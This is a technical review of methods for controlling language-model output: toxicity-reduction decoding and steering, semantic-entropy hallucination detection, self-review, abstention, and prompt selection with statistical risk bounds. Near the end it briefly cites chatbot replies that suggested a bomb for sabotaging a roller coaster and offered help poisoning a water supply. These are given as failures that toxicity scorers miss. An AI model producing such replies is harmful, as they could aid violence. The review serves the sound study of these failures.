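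The evaluation used four models and the 1,199 hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The main comparison is with RAD, which uses a trained reward model to favour less toxic continuations. In the table, the toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of three continuations scored above 0.5. The RAD results there use a medium-to-high strength (β = 75).

| Model | Toxic rate, uncorrected | RAD | TIDE | Perplexity, uncorrected | RAD | TIDE |
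|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 3.54 | 5.19 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 6.7% | 0.3% | 4.28 | 5.33 | 4.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.8% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 3.36 | 5.01 | 4.57 |
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 6.6% | 0.3% | 4.13 | 6.25 | 5.53 |

DExperts did badly in this test, reducing GPT-2 Large's toxic rate only to 56.2%. The prompts were harder than in the original study, and the temperature was 0.1 instead of the usual 1. The system divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature of 0.1 makes the gaps between logits ten times as large. Saglam and Kalogerias blame the low temperature for the failure of SASA, another method that adjusts word probabilities, because a modest correction can't change the choice when one word already has nearly all the probability. The low temperature may also explain DExperts' poor result.

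TIDE's toxic rates are misleadingly low because the same scorer both stops the search and grades the final text. A rate near zero mostly shows that the search usually found text that passed the scorer. Saglam and Kalogerias defend the cutoff of 0.5 by citing the scorer's 88% agreement with human raters, but Gehman and colleagues reported that figure for web documents. For text written by GPT-2, the agreement was 80%.

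To answer this objection, they scored the same continuations with a different classifier, Detoxify, and compared TIDE with RAD at the strength that gave the most similar perplexity. TIDE still had lower average maximum toxicity on all four models. The difference was large for Qwen (0.091 against 0.237) but very small for Llama (0.123 against 0.127) and GPT-2 (0.114 against 0.121). Detoxify is also not fully independent, since its developers trained it on datasets from Jigsaw's competitions. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible.

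Some of the improvement may also come simply from TIDE's extra attempts and its access to the scorer. On GPT-2, TIDE generated and scored around 29 trial continuations per prompt, while the competing methods never used the scorer. A fairer comparison would give another method the same number of attempts and keep the least toxic one. The extra generation also takes time. On Llama, TIDE averaged 9.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.0 for RAD. TIDE will also need a different scorer once Perspective API closes.

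### Shifting attention heads

A third option is to change the model's internal activity while it writes. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on the output of each attention head, selects the heads whose probes best detect toxicity, and shifts their outputs. This selection can pick heads that carry information about toxicity but don't cause it.

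CausalDetox instead ranks heads by their estimated probability of necessity and sufficiency, which here means the probability that the text would be toxic with a given signal in the head and not toxic without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from labelled examples. They fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's output, while allowing for influences that many heads share, such as topic and style. The estimate depends on having captured those influences, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have fully identified the causes of toxic output.

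To find out how to shift a selected head, they run the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences with the same meaning. The average difference between the head's outputs, from toxic to non-toxic, gives the direction v. While the model writes, the system changes the head's output h to

h + α σ v

where σ measures how much the head's output normally varies in that direction and α sets the strength. In the global version, v is the same for every input. The local version finds the stored examples most similar to the current input, averages their differences with more weight on the closest ones, and mixes the result with the global direction in a ratio of three to one.

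Wang and colleagues tested the global version on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, using Detoxify as the scorer. Average toxicity was lower than with the older way of choosing heads in all 12 combinations, though the difference was often smaller than the variation between test runs. For LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with human-written polite versions, the average toxicity score was 0.475 without intervention, 0.379 with the older method and 0.364 with CausalDetox. The largest improvement over the older method was a further reduction of 0.053, for Qwen-7B on the same dataset.

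The local version added little. With LLaMA-3-8B on sentences from another dataset, ToxiGen, using 256 similar examples reduced toxicity from 0.183 to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. With only 64 examples, toxicity was 0.236, higher than with the global version. Finding the examples also slows down every request.

Steering more strongly reduces toxicity but soon ruins the text. For Mistral-7B with 18 heads, raising α from 2 to 5 cut toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046, but perplexity rose from 9.5 to 71.8 and a judge model's fluency rating fell from 1.79 to 0.30. Choosing α by toxicity alone would therefore have selected the setting that produced far less fluent text. At the recommended settings, two people who did not know which method had produced each text rated CausalDetox slightly less fluent than the uncorrected LLaMA (1.79 against 1.89 out of 2). On average, they marked 18.4%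 of CausalDetox's texts as toxic, compared with 24.0% of LLaMA's, a difference of about three texts in a sample of 60.

All these tests were in English, and Wang and colleagues warn that the choice of heads and the strength may not carry over to other languages. Other languages probably have a greater need for this steering. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites a study of 17 languages in which toxicity tended to be higher in those with less available text. Toxicity scorers are also less reliable outside English. For example, Perspective API rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. A control that relied on its scores would interfere too often in German.

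Developers can translate the text into English before scoring it. This sometimes works well, but Dan and colleagues note that translation can itself add or hide toxicity. Better tests now exist, such as RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages with prompts that people adapted for each language and native speakers labelled.

### Safe replies as demonstrations

A model that imitates toxic language in its prompt can also imitate constructive replies. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) uses this to control chatbots. It draws on 42,000 short conversations in which someone says something offensive and gets a constructive reply. When a new message arrives, the system finds the most similar conversations and adds them to the prompt as demonstrations. The system does not edit the model's weights or logits.

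One test of retrieved demonstrations used about 1,000 messages that tend to provoke unsafe replies. A safety classifier labeled 57.8% of the replies from OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, as safe. With ten retrieved demonstrations, the figure rose to 77.6%. Fine-tuning the model on safe replies gave 74.2%, and Self-Debias, which uses what the model has learned about toxic language to avoid it, gave 67.2%. Director, which trains the model to lower the probability of toxic words as it generates text, had the best result at 79.8%.

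But Director's replies were often dull. Its complete answer to one racist remark was "Your opinion is quite wrong." When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of replies for helpfulness and relevance, the model with demonstrations won 69% of its comparisons on average, and Director won 43%.

Human raters compared replies from a larger model, OPT-30B, with and without demonstrations. On the provocative messages, they found the replies with demonstrations more constructive in 57% of cases and less constructive in 14%, and usually more engaging. On messages from the same source as the demonstrations, they again found the replies with demonstrations more constructive, but found them less engaging in 46% of cases and more engaging in 35%.

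Perspective API rated 89.3% of the method's replies as safe, compared with 97.5% of Director's. The API scored each reply without the message that prompted it, and Meade and colleagues suspect that it therefore penalised replies for discussing the prejudice they were objecting to.

Retrieval is the most practical of these methods for companies that rent a model, because it changes only the prompt. If users find a new way to provoke abuse, the developer can add suitable examples to the collection the same day. Random demonstrations from the collection helped too, though similar ones generally worked better. Meade and colleagues tested only conversations of up to two exchanges, so it is unclear whether ten polite examples would outweigh a long hostile history. They also warn that some of the crowdsourced replies may be unsafe. The system would retrieve a bad reply whenever a similar message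 came in, and the model would probably imitate it.

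## Detecting wrong answers from disagreement among samples

Toxicity scores don't reveal factual errors. One way to look for these errors is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

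### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Ten correct answers may use ten different wordings, so counting distinct texts would exaggerate the disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which counts distinct meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually about ten, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A second language model judges this with the question in view, because "Paris" asserts nothing by itself.
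3. Compute the entropy over the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more meanings.

If p(c) is the probability of group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

The standard version finds p(c) by adding the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the simpler version works about as well.

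Suppose the shop's assistant states the refund period ten times. Seven replies give 30 days, two give 60 and one gives 90. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten replies gave the same period, even in different words, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten gave different periods.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the benefit of grouping answers by meaning with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over wordings but 0.33 over meanings.

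The grouping is sometimes wrong. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, their entailment model matched their labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Strict entailment can also be the wrong test. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers landed in separate groups and the system flagged a correct answer.

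Generating the samples takes most of the compute. The entailment model that Kuhn and colleagues used has only 1.5 billion parameters, and it needs to compare each new answer with just one member of each existing group.

### Detection scores

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real Google queries and school arithmetic, using 400 questions from each of five datasets. Some datasets include a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The six models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, each model wrote ten answers at a temperature of 1 for the entropy calculation and one at 0.1 for grading.

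The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), the model's own verdict on its answer | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe trained to predict correctness | 0.687 |

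P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when prompted with its sampled answers and then its best answer. The prompt also contains up to 20 demonstrations of this task, so P(True) itself depends on in-context learning. The probe, which reads the model's final hidden state, performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training, which probably explains why its average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. An AUROC of 0.79 still means that, given a right and a wrong answer, the method ranks them in the wrong order about one time in five.

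Longer texts need extra steps, since two biographies of the same person may differ only because one covers family and the other covers work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy over the questions. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it takes many model calls per paragraph.

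### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy is zero whenever a model reliably gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address such systematic errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these errors made up a greater share of the larger models' mistakes.

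On four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that did not. The low scores are almost guaranteed, since semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples and Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree. Other signals also lost accuracy on these errors, which is more informative. For example, P(True) dropped from 0.76 to 0.63 on Llama 3.1 8B's science answers.

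*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: Llama 3.3 70B and three from OpenAI, the newest being GPT-5.4. The seven datasets included financial summaries and amounts on handwritten cheques. The share of wrong answers whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on the financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, close to guessing on several datasets.

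These figures probably overstate how often the models repeated a mistake exactly. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings had a similarity above a cutoff of between 0.80 and 0.95, rather than testing for entailment. Two amounts that differ in one digit can pass such a cutoff. For GPT-5.4, a related measure that uses the same similarities without a cutoff scored 0.75 on the summaries and 0.77 on the cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for standard semantic entropy. Evidently, the grouping removed some of the disagreement between answers. The tasks also differ from those of 2024, so the lower scores can't be attributed to newer models alone.

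Failures of in-context learning are especially likely to fall into this blind spot because every sample starts from the same prompt. Gemma-2-9B's failures after the planted mistakes are an example. Farquhar and colleagues suggest varying the input, for example by rephrasing the question. The shop could instead leave out a different one of its four demonstrations each time. If the outdated reply alone was causing the error, three answers would be 60 days and one would be 30, and the entropy would rise from 0 to 0.56. This would fail if two demonstrations contained the same mistake.

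*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that models can be highly confident in a wrong answer to a question they answer correctly when asked more directly, so agreement among samples on a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Signals that need fewer samples or look elsewhere

Token probabilities can show uncertainty even when the samples agree. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score is the variance in average log-probability across samples plus the entropy over each token's most likely candidates, averaged over the samples. GPT-5.4's provider returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy term was zero. The variance alone still gave AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81, higher than standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets, though the difference on AmbigQA was negligible.

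TopK also misses some wrong answers. Among questions whose samples formed one group, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had a lower TopK score than the median correct answer. An uninformative signal would put 50% below that median. Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers that combine both kinds of signal. The best of these ranked first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, but the classifiers need labelled errors from the same task.

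A semantic entropy probe can avoid repeated sampling at inference time. Engineers compute semantic entropy for a set of training questions and train the probe to predict it from a hidden state. Nobody has to label any answers, and running the probe adds almost no computation to a reply. However, semantic entropy is zero when the model repeats the same error in every sample, so the probe is not trained to flag those errors.

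Training probes on correctness instead of entropy removes that limitation but requires labels. Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when tested on the other. Tan and colleagues also added a second model that reads the question and the finished answer. A second probe scores this model's hidden state, and the system takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC ranges to 0.81 to 0.93 and 0.79 to 0.88, respectively.

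Using a second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When the second model was much larger, nearly all the information came from it. For Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the probe on Qwen, which scored 0.825 alone. A developer who can run the larger model might prefer to have it answer the question, although reading an answer takes much less computation than writing one.

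Some hallucination probes locate errors in a long reply by scoring every token as the model writes. They are trained on text in which names, dates and citations are labelled as real or invented. An interface can use the scores to highlight a made-up court case before the model finishes the paragraph. Unlike the biography method, these probes require no extra questions, but they do require access to hidden states and a reliable way to label the training text. A probe trained to spot invented entities may miss a false statement about a real one.

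For models available only through an API, SelfCheckGPT compares the reply with other samples one sentence at a time and flags sentences that the samples don't support. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework of the same kind, includes a simple version based on word counts. It pools the reply with the samples and estimates the probability of each word t as

p(t) = (count of t + 1) / (total words + vocabulary size)

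It also adds the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. Suppose the pool contains 400 words with a vocabulary of 100. If "60" occurs only in the original reply, its probability is 2/500, or 0.004. If "30" occurs nine times, its probability is 10/500, or 0.02, so "60" is more suspicious. The method takes very little computing, but a correct and unusual name would look suspicious too, and an error in every sample would look normal.

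### Voting and self-review

These signals help detect wrong answers but don't improve them. The simplest way to improve them is self-consistency, in which the model works through a problem several times and the system returns the most common final answer. It uses the same samples as semantic entropy, so in the refund example the vote would return 30 days and the entropy of 0.80 would measure how divided the replies were.

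Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one and hurts otherwise. If a question has two possible answers and each sample is independently correct with probability 0.6, the majority of 11 samples is correct about 75% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is correct only 25% of the time. With many possible wrong answers, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes, so voting suits arithmetic problems where wrong answers vary. It can't correct an error that most samples copy from the prompt.

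The model can also review and revise its answer. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little this can achieve without outside information. The paper uses CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require a model to apply a long rulebook, manual or set of data supplied in the prompt. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and the model must meet all of them. The small model Qwen3.5-4B solved 183 tasks at the first attempt and 199 after one round of self-review, which repaired 74 failed answers but spoiled 58 correct ones.

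Self-review is a poor default because the model repaired 4.3% of its failed answers and spoiled 32% of its correct ones. At those rates, reviewing every answer would lower the score of any model that already solved more than about 12% of the tasks. A stronger model would presumably review better, but it would also have more correct answers to spoil.

ContextGuard tries to limit the damage by having the model list what it should keep:

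1. The model writes a draft, with a reminder of the instructions and the final request at the end of the prompt.
2. It sorts the content of the draft into requirements met, facts used correctly, things possibly missed and things possibly wrong. Extra checks depend on the task, such as the order of steps in a procedure or the units in a calculation.
3. It revises only the items that may be missing or wrong, and is told to leave everything else alone.
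4. If the revision is much shorter, loses protected content or breaks the required structure, the system returns the draft.

The table compares each method with the model's original 183 correct answers. The number spoiled by plain self-review follows from the totals.

| Method | Tasks solved | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original answer | 183 | – | – |
| Plain self-review | 199 | 74 | 58 |
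| ContextGuard without the list of things to keep | 203 | 108 | 88 |
| ContextGuard | 263 | 140 | 60 |

ContextGuard raised the share of solved tasks from 9.6% to 13.9%, and from 10.4% to 15.8% with the larger Qwen3.5-9B. Removing the list of things to keep increased the number of correct answers it spoiled from 60 to 88. Even with the list, ContextGuard spoiled about as many correct answers as plain self-review did, but it repaired nearly twice as many wrong ones. Some of these changes must come from the reminder and not from the review, because ContextGuard starts from a new draft.

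Plain self-review worked less well on long prompts. On the 133 tasks with more than 32,000 tokens of input, self-review reduced the number solved from seven to four, while ContextGuard raised it to eleven. But on 57 tasks that involved writing or following instructional procedures, ContextGuard reduced the share solved from 14.0% to 5.3%.

Both kinds of review depend on the model to detect its own mistakes. If the shop's assistant has taken the 60-day period from an old reply, it may list that period among the facts to keep. An external check supplies information that the model did not use. Huang and colleagues describe systems that translate a mathematical argument into a formal language so that a proof checker can test it. Similarly, the shop could look up the refund period in its records. Where no such check exists, reviewing only the answers that another signal has flagged would at least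 leave most correct ones untouched.

### Refusing to answer

When a repair is unreliable, the system can abstain by refusing to answer or by passing the question to a person. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the system refuses to answer the 20 with the highest entropy. If the model's answers to 15 of those 20 were wrong, 65 of the remaining 80 are correct. Accuracy on the answered questions rises from 70% to 81% and the number of wrong answers halves, but five users who would have received a correct answer get none.

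The right threshold depends on the cost of an error. If a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, the system should answer only when the probability p of being correct satisfies

p > c / (1 + c)

It should answer when p is above 0.5 if c = 1, and above 0.8 if c = 4. The developer needs a calibration set to find out how often answers with a given semantic entropy are correct, because entropy is not itself a probability of being right. For example, an answer that appears in seven of ten samples doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being right.

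The best signal can depend on how many questions the system may refuse. In the biography test, semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy when the system kept more than 80% of the claims, and P(True) was slightly better when it kept fewer. The benefit of tolerating more false alarms varies by dataset. When Pawar and colleagues raised the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, their methods caught substantially more errors on three datasets, including the cheques, but few more on the financial summaries.

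Samples can disagree because a question has more than one correct answer. In AmbigQA, for example, 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted answers to a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Asking which jurisdiction the user means is a better fallback there than refusing.

Even a system that refused to answer whenever its samples disagreed would miss errors that every sample repeats, because the entropy across those samples is zero.

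## Choosing a prompt with a statistical bound on harm

Developers can prevent some bad replies before release by testing several prompts and keeping a good one. They usually keep the prompt with the best average score on a set of test requests. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) first discard every prompt that might exceed a chosen limit on harm. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models available only through an API. A candidate prompt can contain instructions, demonstrations or both. For example, pairing each of five instructions with each of five demonstrations gives 25 candidates.

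### Why the best average can mislead

Suppose the online shop compares two prompts by the toxicity of the replies. With prompt A, 95% of replies score 0.01 and 5% score 0.60. With prompt B, every reply scores 0.05. Prompt A has the lower average (0.040 against 0.050), but one customer in 20 gets an insulting reply.

Zollo and colleagues distinguish between loss and risk. The loss is the score of a single reply, scaled so that lower is better. The risk is one number that summarises the losses over everyone who uses the system. The mean is the simplest kind of risk, and two others come from finance:

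- Value at risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest value that at least a share β of the losses do not exceed.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β is the average of the worst 1 − β share of the losses.

If Q(p) is the loss at quantile p, then

VaR_β = Q(β) and CVaR_β = [1/(1 − β)] ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from β to 1

At β = 0.925, prompt A has a VaR of only 0.01 because all its insults fall within the worst 7.5% of replies, but its CVaR is 0.40. Prompt B scores 0.05 on both measures, so only CVaR shows that A is the worse choice. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer CVaR in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* because VaR doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond the chosen quantile are.

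A risk measure can also describe how unevenly the loss falls across users. Zollo and colleagues used one such measure, the Gini coefficient, to choose a prompt for summarising patients' medical questions. The prompt they selected produced somewhat worse summaries on average than the best prompt, but its errors were spread more evenly.

The developer sets the highest acceptable risk, α, and the acceptable chance of a mistake, δ. The method then returns a set of prompts for which

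P(every returned prompt has risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability in the guarantee comes from the random choice of the calibration set. With δ = 0.05, an unrepresentative sample would cause the procedure to accept an unsafe prompt in at most 5% of repetitions. This does not mean that each reply has a 95% chance of being harmless. The guarantee requires the calibration requests to be independent draws from the same population as the requests in use.

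### A bound from Hoeffding's inequality

Let R be a prompt's true mean loss and R̂ its mean loss on n independent calibration examples, with every loss between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample looks better than the truth by t or more:

P(R̂ ≤ R − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

R is less than R̂ + t with probability at least 1 − δ. For 3,500 examples and δ = 0.05, t is √(2.996/7,000), or 0.021. If a prompt's mean toxicity on those examples is 0.020, the upper bound on its true mean is 0.041. With 500 examples, t is 0.055, so no prompt could meet a limit of 0.05 even if every calibration reply scored zero. Halving t requires four times as many examples.

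The same inequality can bound VaR. A VaR of at most 0.05 at β = 0.925 means no more than 7.5% of replies score above 0.05. The developer can count each reply above 0.05 as a loss of 1 and every other reply as 0, and then bound the mean loss. With 3,500 examples, a single prompt would pass if no more than 5.4% of its calibration replies scored above 0.05.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple but loose when failures are rare, because it allows for losses that vary as much as possible. If none of 500 replies fails, it gives an upper bound of 5.5% on the failure rate, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.6%. In 100 trials on code generation with 500 examples each, Zollo and colleagues found that a tighter formula, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, stayed much closer to the error rate on new problems. For VaR they used the Berk–Jones bound, which covers all quantiles of the loss at once, so one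 calculation gives valid bounds on VaR and CVaR at every β.

### Allowing for many candidates

Testing many prompts gives unsafe ones more chances to pass by luck. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for independent tests. If N unsafe candidates each pass with probability δ, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, that is 64%.

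Zollo and colleagues handle this with a procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*:

1. For each candidate, start from the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α.
2. Compute a p-value, which limits the probability of a calibration result at least this good if that hypothesis were true. With Hoeffding's inequality, it is exp[−2n(α − R̂)²] when R̂ is below α.
3. Keep the candidate if its p-value is at most δ/N.

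Dividing δ by the number of candidates, N, is called the Bonferroni correction. Each unsafe prompt now passes with probability at most δ/N, so the chance that any of them passes is at most N × δ/N = δ. This holds even if the results are correlated, as they will be when every prompt is tested on the same requests.

With α = 0.05 and 20 candidates, the p-value must be at most 0.0025. On 3,500 examples, a prompt with a mean loss of 0.020 has a p-value of 0.0018 and passes. A prompt with a mean loss of 0.025 has a p-value of 0.013 and fails, although it would have passed as the only candidate.

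The correction is cheap because the margin grows slowly with the number of candidates. The table gives Hoeffding's margin for δ = 0.05.

| Candidates | 500 examples | 3,500 examples |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.038 |

If the developer can guess in advance which candidates are safest, fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The developer tests the candidates in order, starting with the one expected to be safest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe candidate can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The order must not depend on the calibration data. Fixed-sequence testing works better for a numerical threshold, where a stricter setting is usually safer, than for a list of prompts with no natural order.

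The developer can then use the same calibration data to pick the most helpful of the remaining prompts. Reusing data this way would normally bias the result, but the guarantee already covers every prompt that passed.

### A limit on toxic chatbot replies

Zollo and colleagues tried the method on 20 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The chatbot was Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters that is far weaker than today's models. It answered requests from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic compiled for training helpful and harmless assistants. Detoxify scored the replies for toxicity, and another model scored them for helpfulness. Using 3,500 calibration examples, the researchers aimed for 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would score 0.05 or lower for toxicity.

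On new requests, the most helpful prompt overall exceeded this limit, while the most helpful of the prompts that passed stayed within it. A developer could hardly have predicted this from their wording. The prompt that exceeded the limit instructed the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, while the selected one instructed it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind.

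Zollo and colleagues also show the reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity for each prompt. With the most helpful prompt, this was a reply in which the chatbot suggested a bomb to someone who asked how to sabotage a roller coaster and kill everyone on it. With the selected prompt, it was a harmless explanation of what a honky-tonk bar is, and the chatbot refused the roller-coaster request.

Sometimes no candidate prompt passes. For example, Llama 2 7B summarised news articles so poorly, with losses of about 0.80 to 0.85 out of 1, that any valid bound was close to the maximum. The developer then has to write better prompts, improve the model or accept a looser limit.

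### Correcting for a different mix of requests

The guarantee can fail when the requests in use differ from the calibration set. Zollo and colleagues give a correction for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of losses for any given input stays the same. For example, a hospital might have scored summaries of another hospital's notes, but only unscored notes of its own, with more cases of flu. The correction gives more weight to the scored examples that resemble the new ones:

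1. Train a domain classifier to tell the calibration inputs from the new inputs. Its output gives an estimate of each input's importance weight w(x), which is how common the input is in the new population divided by how common it is in the old one. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% probability of being new, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.
2. Keep each scored example with probability w(x)/b, where b is at least as large as the largest weight. This is rejection sampling. If b is 4, an example with weight 4 always stays, while one with weight 0.25 stays one time in 16.
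3. Compute the bound on the examples that remain, of which there are about n/b.
4. Loosen the bound to allow for errors in the weights. If ε is the width of the widest confidence interval for a weight, the correction shifts the quantiles by ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the shift is 0.11, so the bound on the new population's median is the bound on the 61st percentile of the remaining examples.

To test this, Zollo and colleagues took 40,000 scored examples from the ordinary chatbot data and 38,961 unscored requests that people had written to provoke harmful replies, a practice called red teaming. They bounded the median toxicity of one prompt's replies to the hostile requests. The uncorrected bound, which used the ordinary data alone, was 0.00078 and failed because the observed median was 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held. Its confidence was 90%, because the weights and the bound each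 had a 5% chance of being wrong.

This is weak evidence that the correction is useful in practice, because the uncorrected bound was only 6% too low and the corrected one was almost 19 times the observed value. A low median is also little evidence of safety under attack, because it doesn't limit how harmful the worse half of the replies can be.

Later theory helps explain why the corrected bounds are so loose. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a bound for weighted data whose error term grows in proportion to the largest weight. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must answer at least a set share of questions while keeping errors among those answers below a limit. It proves that if a developer knows only the maximum weight, no method can work under every shift consistent with that maximum, however much data is available.

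They therefore restrict the possible shifts by sorting inputs into categories in advance. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified a system in 583 when given the true weights, but in only eight when it had to estimate them. It made no false certifications in either case. Treating estimated weights as exact led to statistically significant violations in 662 settings. When they calibrated on questions about Wikipedia articles and moved to questions about news, the method certified nothing.

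Reweighting does not help if the developer changes the prompt, because the same request can then have a different loss. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a system that refuses questions when the model seems too uncertain. The refusal threshold was set using an ordinary few-shot prompt, with an error limit of 0.10. With a new prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate rose to 0.203. Resetting the threshold on a few hundred labelled examples with the new prompt reduced the error rate to 0.067. The original threshold needed no adjustment for a prompt in formal academic language.

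### Harm that a valid bound allows

A bound on VaR at 92.5% doesn't limit how toxic the other 7.5% of replies can be. At 10,000 replies a day, that is up to 750. They could all go to the same people, so a group that makes up 7% of users could receive abuse every time without the bound being violated. Separate bounds for each group would reveal this, but the developer would need to know who belongs to which group and have enough examples from each. To estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in the calibration set, the developer would have to extrapolate from it.

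The bound also covers only harm as the scorer measures it. In a sample reply from Zollo and colleagues' appendix, a user asked for the best way to poison a large water supply, and the chatbot offered to help and asked what kind of poisoning the user was interested in. The reply is dangerous but polite, so a toxicity classifier, which looks for offensive language, could miss it.

If the scorer measures the right thing but makes mistakes, the developer can adjust the limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small set of human labels to estimate how often a judge model flags bad replies (TPR) and acceptable ones (FPR). When the true failure rate is α, the judge flags a share

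α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) α

If the judge flags 60% of bad replies and 1% of acceptable ones, it flags only 3.95% of all replies when the true failure rate is 5%. A system with 4.5% of its replies flagged would therefore appear to meet a 5% limit, although its true failure rate is 5.9%. To pass, the flagged share has to be even lower than 3.95%, because the judge's rates of flagging bad and acceptable replies are estimates. With 10,000 judged replies and 1,000 human labels, 50 of them for bad replies, the judge would have to flag fewer than about 3.1% for the system to pass at 95% confidence.

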